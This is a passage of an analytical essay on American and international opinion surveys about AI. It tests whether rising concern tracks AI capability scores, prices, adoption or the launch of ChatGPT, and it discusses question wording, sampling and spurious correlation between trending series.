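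*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a price index for AI services. To avoid depending on one test, it measures quality with a single capability score for each model, estimated from many benchmarks in much the same way as the ECI. Ten of the benchmarks are anchors that connect older models to newer ones. Any error in the capability scores carries over into the prices, and the error is larger for some models than for others.

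Most people never saw the price fall. ChatGPT was free when it launched with GPT-3.5, so its users would have noticed no difference between $20 and $0.07. Subscribers pay by the month instead of by the token, so for them progress means a better product for their money. Zvi quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that $20 a month now buys access to a model that "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". Falling prices mostly affect people indirectly, through the businesses that adopt AI, so a test of the price version would need to track what those businesses do. The price per token is only a rough guide to that, because a model that writes thousands of words of reasoning before it answers can cost more per task even when each token is cheaper.

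### How many people AI reaches

Adoption, the share of people who use AI, measures its reach more directly than price does. Quinnipiac found that 51% of Americans had used AI to research a topic by March 2026, up from 37% in April 2025. Over the same period, the share who had used it to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%, and to create images from 16% to 24%. The share who said they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%.

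These questions don't distinguish people who tried a chatbot once from people who rely on one all day. In a Quinnipiac poll, only 21% said AI affected their daily lives a lot, barely changed from a year earlier, although many more people were using AI.

People also use AI without knowing it. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2022 international survey in which 68% of adults had used common tools that contain AI, but 41% were unaware that the tools used it. Half did not know that email filters use AI. Part of any rise in reported use may therefore come from people learning to recognise AI in tools they already used. This matters less for research on concern, because a spam filter that people don't think of as AI probably doesn't make them worry about AI.

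### How capable people think AI is

People's beliefs about what AI can do link its actual abilities to how they feel about it. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) compares Americans' views in 2023 and 2026 on whether AI performs various tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. The share who answered "worse" fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of the movement was towards "about as well", with little change in the share who thought AI was better. Opinions of AI's hiring recommendations hardly changed. Help with homework was the only task for which the share who thought AI was better rose, from 26% to 29%.

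Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, METR's time horizon grew about 180-fold. Comparing this growth with Gallup's survey is a little unfair because Gallup did not ask about programming, but it shows how much measured and perceived capability can differ.

Quinnipiac asked about speed instead. In March 2026, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast, and 8% said not as fast. The answers depend on what people expected. Someone who read about AI every day and correctly predicted its progress would answer "about as fast", and so would someone who had neither expected nor noticed any progress. If people adjust their expectations each year, the share answering "faster" could stay at 51% even while AI speeds up.

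If public concern about AI plateaus, people may not have noticed its progress, or they may have got used to it. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only by asking people how capable they think AI is as well as how worried they are. Dreksler and colleagues describe one project that covered both, a German tracker called MeMo:KI. Between 2020 and 2024, it surveyed about a thousand people at a time on which tasks they thought AI could do and how they weighed its risks against its benefits.

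### Questions about worry

Surveys of worry about AI often measure what people think rather than how they feel. In a database of 189 opinion surveys on AI, Dreksler and colleagues found that 88% of the questions concerned what people know or think, 7% behaviour and only 4% emotions. Gallup's question about whether AI does more harm than good measures a judgement, and a person can judge AI harmful without worrying about it.

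Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) asks people how they feel about AI and offers three answers: more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Each answer compares concern with excitement, so a person's answer can change even if their concern doesn't. Suppose a teacher who has just discovered chatbots is moderately worried about AI and equally excited. A year later the novelty has worn off, but she is just as worried. She now counts as "more concerned than excited", which raises the headline figure.

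Quinnipiac avoids this by asking about concern and excitement separately. In March 2026, 80% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited, so at least 15% were both.

Max Roser (2026) compared five American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, written for the research website Our World in Data. Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos all used probability samples, meaning they chose people at random. The table gives figures from three of these pollsters and includes two more Quinnipiac questions.

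| Question | Pollster and date | Negative answer | Middle answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned or more excited? | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| More harm or more good to society? | Gallup, May 2026 | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| More harm or more good in your daily life? | Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 55% | None (11% gave no opinion) | 34% |
| How concerned are you that AI may make your job obsolete? (employed people only) | Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 30% very or somewhat | None | 69% not so concerned or not at all |
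| How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac, September 2026, as cited by Roser | 73% very or somewhat | None | 27% all other answers |

Many people take a middle answer when a pollster offers one. Gallup and Quinnipiac both asked about harm and good, but only Gallup let people say "equal amounts", and 52% did. Gallup's negative share was 16 points lower than Quinnipiac's, and its positive share was 25 points lower. As a result, pessimists outnumbered optimists by less than two to one in Quinnipiac's poll and by more than four to one in Gallup's. The middle answer may not account for the whole difference, because Gallup asked about society and Quinnipiac asked about daily life. To isolate its effect, a pollster would have to ask random halves of the same sample the same question, with the middle answer offered to only one half.

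Leaving out the middle answer when reporting results is equally misleading. Dreksler and colleagues give a British example in which 28% thought AI had more risks than benefits, 14% thought the reverse, and 43% thought the risks and benefits were equal. Reporting only that few people are pessimistic, or that pessimists outnumber optimists by two to one, would leave out the 43%, who were the largest group.

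Roser concludes that more Americans are negative than positive about AI however the pollster asks. That holds for all five of his surveys, but it isn't a general rule. In May 2023 Britain's Office for National Statistics asked people to rate AI's impact on society from 0 to 10, and 41% gave a score on the positive side and 27% on the negative side. In the same month the polling company YouGov found 35% of British adults pessimistic about AI's impact and 19% optimistic. The two polls used different samples as well as different questions, so it is hard to say which caused the reversal.

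Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially" threaten humanity's survival, which puts the idea in front of people who may never have considered it. The 73% may therefore be weaker evidence than Roser takes it to be that most Americans believe there is such a risk. The share who were "very concerned" was 38%, the same as the share who were very concerned about AI in general in Quinnipiac's March poll. That may be a coincidence, but perhaps some people were expressing general unease about AI rather than a particular view on extinction.

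Asking how often people worry would help distinguish a lasting fear from an opinion formed only when a pollster calls. Such questions are rare, though Dreksler and colleagues mention a 2023 survey question about how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. Questions about the most important issue facing the country measure salience, so AI may drop several places when petrol prices double, even if people are just as worried about it as before.

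### Comparing one year with another

Answers to a repeated survey question may not be comparable if its introduction changes. In 2021 Pew introduced its question by explaining that AI programs learn tasks that humans typically do, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures". Later surveys dropped the explanation. Recognising speech sounds fairly harmless, so the explanation may have held concern down in 2021. If so, dropping it should have raised concern in the next survey, in December 2022, but the share of people who were more concerned than excited only went from 37% to 38%. Real concern could have fallen and hidden the effect of the wording, though this seems unlikely. The change of wording can't explain the later rise to 52%, because the surveys before and after that rise used the same question.

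How pollsters recruit respondents can affect the results more than how they word the questions. Pew, Gallup, Annenberg and Ipsos recruit their panels at random, mostly by mail, and Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers. Anyone can join an opt-in panel. Among the AI surveys whose sampling method was known to Dreksler and colleagues, only 18% used probability samples, which are drawn at random. As an example of how opt-in polls can mislead, Roser cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its random panel, 3% agreed.

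Careless answers can produce a result like that, and they distort rare opinions far more than common ones. Suppose a tenth of the people in a survey click "yes" or "no" at random. An opinion held by 3% of people will then appear to be held by almost 8%, while one held by 52% will still show up as 52%. This kind of error would therefore have little effect on the result of Pew's headline question, but it would distort results for questions about an unusual fear or an unusual willingness to act on it. Opt-in panels may also attract people who spend a lot of time online and have therefore seen more of AI than most people have. Matching the panel to the population by age would not be enough to correct for this.

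The meaning of "AI" has also changed. In 2018 only 28% of American adults knew that Netflix and Amazon used AI for their recommendations, and a quarter of people in a British survey from around the same time thought AI simply meant robots. In 2026 Quinnipiac defined AI to respondents using the examples of "creating text, images, and making decisions". A woman who told Pew in 2021 that she was not very concerned may have been thinking of her voice assistant. If she is worried in 2026, she may be thinking of the program that screens her job applications, and feel the same about the voice assistant as she did before.

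If better AI changes what people think of when they hear the word "AI", and they worry more as a result, that is one way capability could raise concern, so for some purposes the change in meaning is not an error. But a rise in measured concern doesn't necessarily mean that people have changed their minds about anything they already knew. A pollster could avoid this problem by asking every year about one specific use of AI, such as facial recognition by the police, though the question would miss any worry about kinds of AI that didn't exist when the series began.

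## American surveys set against AI progress, 2021 to 2026

A pollster can follow concern over time only by asking the same question repeatedly. At least four organisations have done this with American adults.

Pew Research Center has the longest series, with six surveys since November 2021. Gallup and Bentley University have asked every spring since 2023 whether AI does more harm than good. The share who answered "more harm" was 40% in Bentley-Gallup (2023), 31% in both Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and Gallup (2025), and 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac University asked a similar question about people's day-to-day lives in 2025 and 2026.

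Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charitable funders, asks in a series of surveys how much people worry about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. The first was an online poll (Rethink Priorities, 2023). *Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and Moss, 2024) reports one of the later surveys.

| Pollster and worried answer | Field dates | Adults surveyed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: "more concerned than excited" | Nov 1–7, 2021 | – | 37% |
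| | Dec 12–18, 2022 | – | 38% |
| | Jul 31–Aug 6, 2023 | – | 52% |
| | Aug 12–18, 2024 | – | 51% |
| | Jun 9–15, 2025 | 5,023 | 50% |
| | Jun 22–28, 2026 | 3,488 | 52% |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | May 8–15, 2023 | 5,458 | 40% |
| | Apr 29–May 6, 2024 | 5,835 | 31% |
| | May 5–12, 2025 | 3,007 | 31% |
| | May 4–11, 2026 | – | 39% |
| Quinnipiac University: AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | Apr 3–7, 2025 | 1,562 | 44% |
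| | Mar 19–23, 2026 | 1,397 | 55% |
| Rethink Priorities: worry "a fair amount" or more | Apr 14, 2023 | 2,444 | Lower than in 2024 |
| | June 2023 | – | Lower than in 2024 |
| | Jul–Sep 2024 | 4,890 | 41% |
| | Feb–Apr 2025 | About 5,600 | 44% |

A dash marks a survey whose size the pollster left out when reporting the trend.

Pew's change of wording after 2021 was smaller than it looks. Pew removed an explanation from its question on concern, but in Pew Research Center (2025) that explanation still introduces the question just before, which asks how much people have heard about AI.

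The four series show different trends after 2023. Taken alone, Pew's figures suggest that concern stopped rising, while Quinnipiac's suggest that it climbed fast.

### Pew's question and the capabilities index

Pew's series is long enough to compare with the ECI, Epoch AI's capability score. At the time of Pew's August 2023 survey, the best score was GPT-4's 125.8. According to the AI news site The Decoder, GPT-4 kept the lead until February 2024. At the next three surveys, the best ECI scores were 130.0, 148.0 and 162.5.

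A correlation measures how closely two series move together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 to 1 (they rise and fall in step). Calculating it involves multiplying each survey's distance from the average on one measure by its distance from the average on the other. The averages are 141.6 for the index and 51.25% for concern.

| Survey | Best ECI score | Distance from average | More concerned than excited | Distance from average | Product |
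|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 125.8 | −15.8 | 52% | +0.75 | −11.83 |
| August 2024 | 130.0 | −11.6 | 51% | −0.25 | +2.89 |
| June 2025 | 148.0 | +6.4 | 50% | −1.25 | −8.03 |
| June 2026 | 162.5 | +20.9 | 52% | +0.75 | +15.69 |

The products add up to −1.28. The squared distances add up to 862 for the index and 2.75 for concern, so the correlation is

−1.28 / √(862 × 2.75) = −0.03

There is no relationship between the index and public concern. The index rose by 37 points, or about seven doublings of METR's time horizon at Epoch's rate of five points per doubling, but concern ended exactly where it started.

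The correlation of −0.03 is much less precise than it appears. If Pew had found 53% in 2026 instead of 52%, the correlation would have been 0.30, and with 51% it would have been −0.53. Pew's margin of error that year was 1.8 points, so either result could easily have come from the same population. When one series barely changes, its correlation with anything else depends mostly on sampling noise.

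The flat trend in concern since August 2023 is better evidence than the correlation. If concern had risen by one point a year from then, it would have reached about 55% by June 2026, and samples of this size would probably have shown the difference. Concern could still be rising steadily with AI's power, but only if each improvement in AI adds very little worry or Pew's question doesn't detect the added worry.

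### Adding the surveys of 2021 and 2022

Including two earlier surveys completely changes the pattern, though it requires some guesswork about AI capability at the time. Epoch AI has extended its index back to December 2021, a month after Pew's first survey, but warns that the estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. It also estimates that AI improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024. Counting back from GPT-4's release in March 2023 at that pace gives a best score of about 124 in December 2022 and 115 in November 2021.

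With those two points added, the correlation rises from −0.03 to 0.65. It could be higher. The Decoder describes GPT-4 as an outlier at its launch, which suggests that the models before it were much weaker than a steady pace implies. If the early scores were 110 and 100, the correlation would be 0.81.

With the same question and the same index, the relationship between capability and concern can look strong if the chart starts in 2021 and absent if it starts in 2023. The difference is due entirely to the jump between December 2022 and August 2023. The two surveys before the jump are low on both measures and the four after it are all high on concern, so a line fitted to all six slopes upwards regardless of the trend within each group.

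The index isn't needed to produce this result. Numbering the surveys from one to six and correlating those numbers with Pew's percentages gives 0.82. Anything that rose steadily over the same period would probably correlate about as well, even if it had nothing to do with AI.

Each of these surveys covers thousands of people but provides only one observation of how concern relates to AI capability. By the usual test, a correlation across four observations must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant, and one across six must exceed 0.81. These thresholds are too low because the test assumes that the observations are independent, and each year's level of AI capability depends on the previous year's.

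### Why trending series correlate

The economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold showed in 1974 how badly that assumption can mislead. They used a computer to generate pairs of unrelated random walks, series in which each value equals the previous value plus a random step. The standard test for a relationship gave a significant result for about three-quarters of the pairs, when it should have done so for about one in twenty.

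Two unrelated random walks can appear correlated because each tends to drift away from its starting point and stay away for a while. If both drift up during the same period, their high values coincide, and so do their low values. A standard significance test counts each match as independent evidence, though all the matches result from the same two drifts. Series with a steady upward trend have the same problem, and many things have risen since 2021, including rents, AI investment and the number of articles about chatbots.

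The usual remedy is to compare changes instead of levels. If capability drives concern fairly quickly, concern should rise most in the periods when capability rises most. Two unrelated trends would probably fail this test, because their largest rises would be unlikely to come in the same periods.

Pew's own data contain a good example. The share of Americans who had heard or read "a lot" about AI was 26% in December 2022, 33% in 2023, 40% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center. Its correlation with concern over those four surveys is 0.69, which seems to support the idea that people worry because they hear more. But the share grew by exactly seven points each time, while concern rose by 14 points and then fell by one point twice. Nothing in the steady growth of one explains the sudden jump in the other. (Attention might still matter in some other way, for instance if the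 first things people heard were the most alarming.)

The same comparison for capability looks like this:

| Period | Change in best ECI score | Change in concern |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 to December 2022 | Very uncertain | +1 |
| December 2022 to August 2023 | Very uncertain | +14 |
| August 2023 to August 2024 | +4.2 | −1 |
| August 2024 to June 2025 | +18.0 | −1 |
| June 2025 to June 2026 | +14.5 | +2 |

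In the ten months to June 2025, the index made its largest measured gain, while concern fell by one point. The results for the two earliest periods depend on guesses about how GPT-4's predecessors would have scored on a test they mostly never took. With early scores of 115 and 124, the correlation between the five pairs of changes is −0.59, but with 100 and 110, it is 0.37. The correlation is therefore not very informative, since its sign depends on those guesses.

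Comparing changes is safer, but it can miss real effects. Each change combines the sampling errors of two surveys, so small real shifts can't be distinguished from error. It also misses delayed effects unless the researcher looks for them. If an advance in 2024 worried people only in 2026, both years would seem to be evidence against a link.

### The same surveys and the price of AI

The AI Index estimates the price of GPT-3.5's level of performance in November 2022 and October 2024, and Pew ran surveys close to both dates. If the price fell at a constant percentage rate from $20 per million tokens, it was about $2.50 at the time of Pew's August 2023 survey and 12 cents a year later. On that assumption, concern rose by 14 points while the price fell to about an eighth of its starting level, then dropped by a point while the price fell to about a twentieth of its August 2023 level. In Gallup's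 series, the share who saw more harm than good fell by nine points between May 2023 and May 2024, when the price was also falling quickly.

This gives little support to the claim that cheaper AI quickly makes people more worried. It doesn't refute a slower version of the price argument, in which employers take a year or two to build cheap AI into their products and staffing plans. The price series also ends before the 2025 and 2026 surveys and has no value for 2021, when nobody could buy GPT-3.5's level of performance.

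Adoption might be a better measure than price to compare with public concern. Between Quinnipiac's two polls, the share of Americans who used AI for research rose by 14 points, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11. This is consistent with the argument that concern rises with AI's power, but any two changing measures correlate perfectly when there are only two data points, so a third poll would be more useful than any calculation on the first two.

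### One step in 2023

The simplest reading of Pew's series is that concern rose once, in the seven and a half months between the December 2022 and August 2023 surveys. That period included most of ChatGPT's first year and the release of GPT-4. Concern has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that, as concern rose, the share who were equally concerned and excited fell by ten points and the share who were more excited fell by five. This pattern fits the visibility version.

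Rethink Priorities' surveys are partly consistent with this. They show that worry rose after the spring of 2023 and had almost stopped rising by 2025. Rethink Priorities summarises each change as a *probability of superiority*, the chance that a randomly chosen person from the later survey reports more worry than a randomly chosen person from the earlier one, usually with ties split evenly. A value of 50% means no change. Comparing early 2025 with April 2023 gives 59%, with June 2023 gives 57%, and with the summer of 2024 gives only 51% (range 50% to 52%).

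These figures can't show whether the rise ended by August 2023, as Pew's series suggests, or continued into 2024. The rise was also modest. In 2024, 60% of Americans told Rethink Priorities that they worried about AI only a little bit or not at all, while half told Pew they were more concerned than excited. Many of those who were "more concerned" were evidently not very worried.

Gallup's results fit the single step badly. Its surveys began after ChatGPT's release, so they could not have recorded a jump, but they should have shown a plateau. Instead, the share who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% to 31% within a year. The middle answer gained about six of those nine points and the positive answer about three. The share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly also grew, from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025.

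Over roughly the same year, one pollster found a large improvement in attitudes, another found no change and a third found a small deterioration. Gallup's samples were large, and its margin of error in 2023 was 1.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Differences between the questions probably explain much of it. Gallup asks people to judge AI's effects, and those who were starting to use chatbots could have judged them less harshly while remaining uneasy about where the technology was going.

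### A ceiling in Pew's question

Concern may have kept growing after 2023 without showing up in Pew's results. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now frightened would give the same answer both times. That answer, "more concerned than excited," is the most concerned one available, and 52% of Americans have already chosen it.

Nationally, the share of people who felt more concerned than excited still had room to rise. In June 2026, 37% of Americans felt equally concerned and excited, and any of them could have become more concerned, as many in that group apparently did in 2023. The share who felt more excited had less room to fall, at 10% in 2023 and 9% in 2026.

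Pew's results by age show that its question can still detect large changes in concern. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The national figure stayed flat partly because these changes happened to cancel out.

A question with more levels can detect increases in the intensity of concern that Pew's three answers would miss. Rethink Priorities offers five levels, and between summer 2024 and early 2025 it found almost no change, apart from a slight shift from "only a little bit" to "a fair amount". This suggests that the ceiling on Pew's answers hid hardly any rise in concern during that period.

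A ceiling in Pew's three-way question becomes a more plausible explanation after the spring of 2025, since Gallup and Quinnipiac both recorded clear increases in concern while Pew's figure moved by two points. Pew could test this by repeating a question from June 2025, when 25% of respondents rated the risks of AI for society "very high" and another 32% "high". If the "very high" share has since grown much faster than the share who are more concerned than excited, the three-way question has missed some of the rise in concern.

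### A second rise in 2026

Gallup's "more harm" share rose from 31% in May 2025 to 39% in May 2026, and Quinnipiac's rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. But Pew's increase from 50% to 52% is too small to distinguish from chance, because the margin of error on the difference between its two surveys is about 2.4 points.

The rise in the Gallup figure only brings it back to within a point of its 2023 level, because attitudes had improved before they got worse again. Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops* (2026), an article on a Turkish news site that gives the dates of Gallup's latest survey, wrongly assigns the 31% to 2023, which makes it look as if hostility mounted for three years. AI capability, by contrast, has grown steadily. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024.

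Some of Quinnipiac's 11-point rise in pessimism may have come from people forming an opinion for the first time. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share who expected more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%. But the public did become more negative, since the share of pessimists among people with an opinion rose from 54% to 62%.

The order of the questions changed too. In 2025 Quinnipiac University asked people which tasks they used AI for just before asking whether it would do more good or harm. In 2026 it asked how concerned they were about AI and whether it was developing faster than they expected before the question about good or harm, and left the question about tasks until much later. People who have just listed the tasks they use AI for may well answer more favorably than people who have just been asked about their concerns. The effect could be small, but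 it would be in the same direction as the reported change.

The two Quinnipiac polls can't be used to tell whether confidence in medical uses of AI fell, because their questions covered different things. In 2025, 59% thought AI would do more good than harm for "medical advances", and in 2026, 43% thought so about "health care". A person can expect AI to discover new drugs and still dread having it handle her insurance claim.

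The evidence for a second rise is strongest on jobs, where all three pollsters found an increase.

| Question | Earlier result | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: AI will lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June) |
| Gallup: AI will reduce the number of US jobs over the next 10 years | 75% (2023), 75% (2024), 73% (2025) | 79% (May) |
| Quinnipiac University: AI is likely to decrease job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March) |
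| Quinnipiac University: very or somewhat concerned that AI may make own job obsolete (employed people only) | 21% (April 2025) | 30% (March) |

Gallup's figure hardly moved for three surveys and then rose by six points. Quinnipiac found the same pattern in the share of workers who feared for their own jobs, which was essentially unchanged between May 2023 and April 2025 and then rose by nine points in under a year. The share of workers who were "very concerned" rose from 6% to 10%. The order of Quinnipiac's questions can't explain what Gallup and Pew found, and the three organisations recruit their respondents separately.

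Most of these questions measure what people expect, which is not quite the same as what worries them. In Gallup's 2024 survey, 59% of people who thought AI did more good than harm still expected it to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 88% of those who thought it did more harm. The two opinions can also change separately. Between 2023 and 2024, the share who thought AI did more harm fell by nine points, while the share who expected job losses stayed at 75%. The question about people's own jobs comes closer to measuring worry, and its 2026 figure is still less than a third.

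The rise might be a delayed response to faster progress. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, so a delay of a year or two would roughly fit the timing. But nobody predicted the length of the delay, and a researcher who chooses it afterward can match almost any rise in concern to some earlier advance in AI. The harm version explains the same figures at least as well. If people were responding to layoffs, or to news of layoffs, their expectations about jobs should have moved more than their answers to Pew's broad question about daily life, and they did.

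## What changed after the launch of ChatGPT

Pew recorded its one large rise in concern in the eight months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The launch was a *natural experiment*, an event outside researchers' control that lets them compare opinion before and after. It is particularly useful for testing the visibility version of the claim, because AI barely became more capable that day. ChatGPT ran on a descendant of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had described in 2020 and already sold to software developers, but now anyone could try it for free on a web page.

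Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, note that OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E, had caused far less discussion than ChatGPT. They suggest this is partly because many more jobs involve writing than making pictures, so more people could see something of their own work in ChatGPT.

The launch of ChatGPT was an experiment without a control group, because ChatGPT became famous almost everywhere at once. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,488 Swiss adults in the summer of 2023, and only 54 had never heard of ChatGPT. That is too few to compare with everyone else (the margin of error on their answers would be about 13 points), and those people were probably unusual in other ways. Researchers can therefore only compare one date with another, and anything else that happened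 in between could have caused the difference.

### More nervous, less accepting

Baumann and colleagues surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022 and repeated the questionnaire in July and August 2023. Respondents considered seven decisions that an AI system might make: spotting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing an illness, choosing candidates for a job interview, ending a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner. Averaged over all seven, the share who found it "not acceptable at all" for AI to make the decision rose from 23.87% to 30.09%. The share who wanted humans to decide without help from AI rose from 18% to 26%.

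Some of this was probably a hardening of existing objections. The share who chose the milder answer, "rather not acceptable", fell from 23% to 22%, so the total who objected rose by only five points, from 47% to 52%. The change was uneven. Baumann and colleagues report a significant fall in acceptance for four of the seven decisions in one part of their paper and for five in another. University graduates hardly changed their views, while people with less education grew more critical. Women became significantly less accepting of AI in five of the seven decisions, but men did so only for loans.

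In both surveys, people first read the same description of AI, which gave examples such as Amazon's Alexa and self-driving cars and excluded "unrealistic" systems like Skynet, the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films. This should have kept the meaning of "AI" roughly the same in both surveys, although Baumann and colleagues can't be sure that it did. If it did, the result is slightly odd, because a chatbot has little in common with the software a parole board might use. People may have judged one kind of AI by what they had learned about another. Acceptance also differs from worry, because someone can object on principle to a computer releasing prisoners without feeling anxious about it.

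*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which asked 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021 and 1,169 in April and May 2023 about harm from AI. The share who agreed that AI "may be harmful to me personally" rose from 50.7% to 58.7%. More people also thought AI might harm other Americans (64.5% to 70.4%) and future generations (69.2% to 74.7%). Concern about personal harm was the least common of the three but grew the most, as one would expect if people had begun to encounter AI themselves. However, agreeing that AI "may be harmful" doesn't show strong concern, since many people would say the same of cars and still drive.

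Surveys by Ipsos, an international polling company, found that the share of people who said products and services using AI made them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in May and June 2023, according to Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). The second survey covered 22,816 people in 31 countries. Nervousness increased in all 24 countries that Ipsos surveyed both times, with rises ranging from one percentage point in South Africa to 24 in Italy.

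In the United States, agreement with the Ipsos statement rose by 11 points. Pew's jump from 38% to 52% could have come from a loss of excitement alone, but the Ipsos statement mentions only nervousness, so Americans probably did become more uneasy.

### What stayed the same

Nervousness about AI rose, but people's overall view of its benefits and drawbacks did not worsen. In the same Ipsos surveys, the share who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks went up slightly, from 52% to 54%. In the Netherlands, nervousness rose by 14 points while the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 33% to 43%. The share who said AI had already changed their daily lives profoundly was 49% both times, but the share who expected it to do so within three to five years rose from 60% to 66%. People seem to have been reacting more to what they expected from AI than to what had already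 happened to them, which does not fit well with the harm version of the claim.

American local officials showed a similar pattern. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, with a much larger increase among Republicans (43% to 68%) than among Democrats (75% to 84%). The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to the year 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, while the share who expected it to be positive fell from 37% to 22%.

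The officials also predicted how AI would affect jobs, surveillance, misinformation, mental health and about a dozen other things between 2025 and 2050. None of these answers changed significantly, which is strange given that the officials became much more pessimistic about AI in general.

The explanation may be partly statistical. Hatz and colleagues could have missed modest changes, because they showed each official only 10 of the 17 questions about specific effects and used a strict test to account for the many comparisons. They also used the question about 2100 to measure the result of an experiment within the survey, so what officials read during the experiment may have influenced their answers. But the rise in support for regulation passed the same strict test. Perhaps officials had heard that sensible people now wanted AI regulated, and agreed without working out what they expected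 AI to do.

Opinions on whether to build artificial general intelligence seem not to have changed much either. Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) describes a study in which the sociologist Jason Jones and the computer scientist Steven Skiena asked nearly 500 Americans in March 2021, and nearly 500 others in April 2023, about a computer system that could perform any intellectual task a human can. In 2023 people were more confident that someone could build such a system and more opposed to giving it human rights. Jones and Skiena found no significant change in opinions on whether anyone *should* build it, and people were weakly in favour both times.

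A few weeks later, however, in a supplementary AIMS survey, 63% of Americans supported a ban on artificial general intelligence "that is smarter than humans". The two surveys recruited people differently, but the wording may matter more, because people may see a machine that can do what they do as useful and a smarter one as a rival. AIMS has no 2021 data on this question, so it can't show whether the launch increased support for a ban. In AIMS, support for banning *sentient* AI rose from 57.7% in 2021 to 61.5% in 2023, but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance after Anthis and colleagues corrected for the number of questions they were comparing.

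### Who joined the discussion on Twitter

The mood might instead have soured through a composition effect. Rauchfleisch and colleagues argue that the discussion of ChatGPT on Twitter became more critical mainly because sceptics joined it late, and that the early enthusiasts had not changed their minds.

One study covered every tweet its researchers could find that mentioned ChatGPT between 30 November 2022 and 1 February 2023, about 3.8 million tweets from 1.6 million users. A later OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, labelled each tweet as positive, neutral or negative towards ChatGPT. In a random sample of 500 tweets, its labels matched a human reader's 87% of the time. It labelled 51% of the tweets neutral and 31% positive, which leaves about 18% negative.

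Rauchfleisch and colleagues used the same model to guess users' countries and occupations from their profiles. They then used a standard American database of jobs to look up how much writing, programming and mathematics each occupation requires. They had both an occupation and a country for about 313,000 users, roughly a fifth of the total.

They then estimated how these characteristics related to the date of a user's first tweet about ChatGPT and to the attitude that users expressed:

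- Each step up the scale of programming skill went with a roughly 10% higher chance of joining at any given moment. People in occupations that require more writing joined slightly later.
- Each step up the writing scale lowered the odds that a tweet was positive instead of neutral by about 10%. Each step up the mathematics scale raised them by about 9%.
- Users from countries with more individualistic cultures joined earlier and were more negative.

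Newcomers can change the tone of a discussion. On 10 December, for example, a user described making a children's book over a weekend with ChatGPT and an image generator. Writers, editors and artists responded angrily, and some called the book stolen or soulless. Many of them may never have liked the idea of such a tool, but now they had a reason to say so.

The statistical results fit the argument less well than this story does. Programmers joined early, but after accounting for mathematics and writing, they were no more positive than anyone else. People in mathematical occupations were more positive but did not join significantly earlier. Users from individualistic countries joined early and were less positive, which should have made the early discussion more critical. Only the writers fit the argument, because they joined late and were less enthusiastic. Even they were no more likely than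 others to post negative tweets, but they posted neutral ones more often.

The most direct evidence comes from an additional calculation. Rauchfleisch and colleagues gave each user an average score between −1 (all tweets negative) and +1 (all positive) and compared it with the day the user joined. Each day's delay went with a score about 0.001 lower. Over the whole nine weeks that adds up to about 0.06, the same as if six users in every hundred had switched from neutral to negative. (The published figure is rounded, so the gap before rounding could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.09.)

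Early users could have changed their opinions and still produced this result. Suppose everyone on Twitter scored +0.3 in December and, as the novelty wore off, +0.1 in January. Someone who tweeted equally often in both months would average +0.2, while someone who joined in January would average +0.1. The late joiner would look more sceptical even though everyone's opinion had changed by the same amount. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to check whether individual users who tweeted in both months scored lower in January. Rauchfleisch and colleagues do not report such a test. They also cite an analysis by Koonchanok, Pan and Jang in which negative sentiment about ChatGPT on Twitter declined over time, so it isn't certain that the discussion as a whole became more negative.

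The composition effect is therefore plausible but unproven. It is still a good reason to distrust social media as a measure of public concern, because people choose when to post, and those who feel threatened may not do so until AI becomes a subject in their own profession.

### Could the surveys have the same problem?

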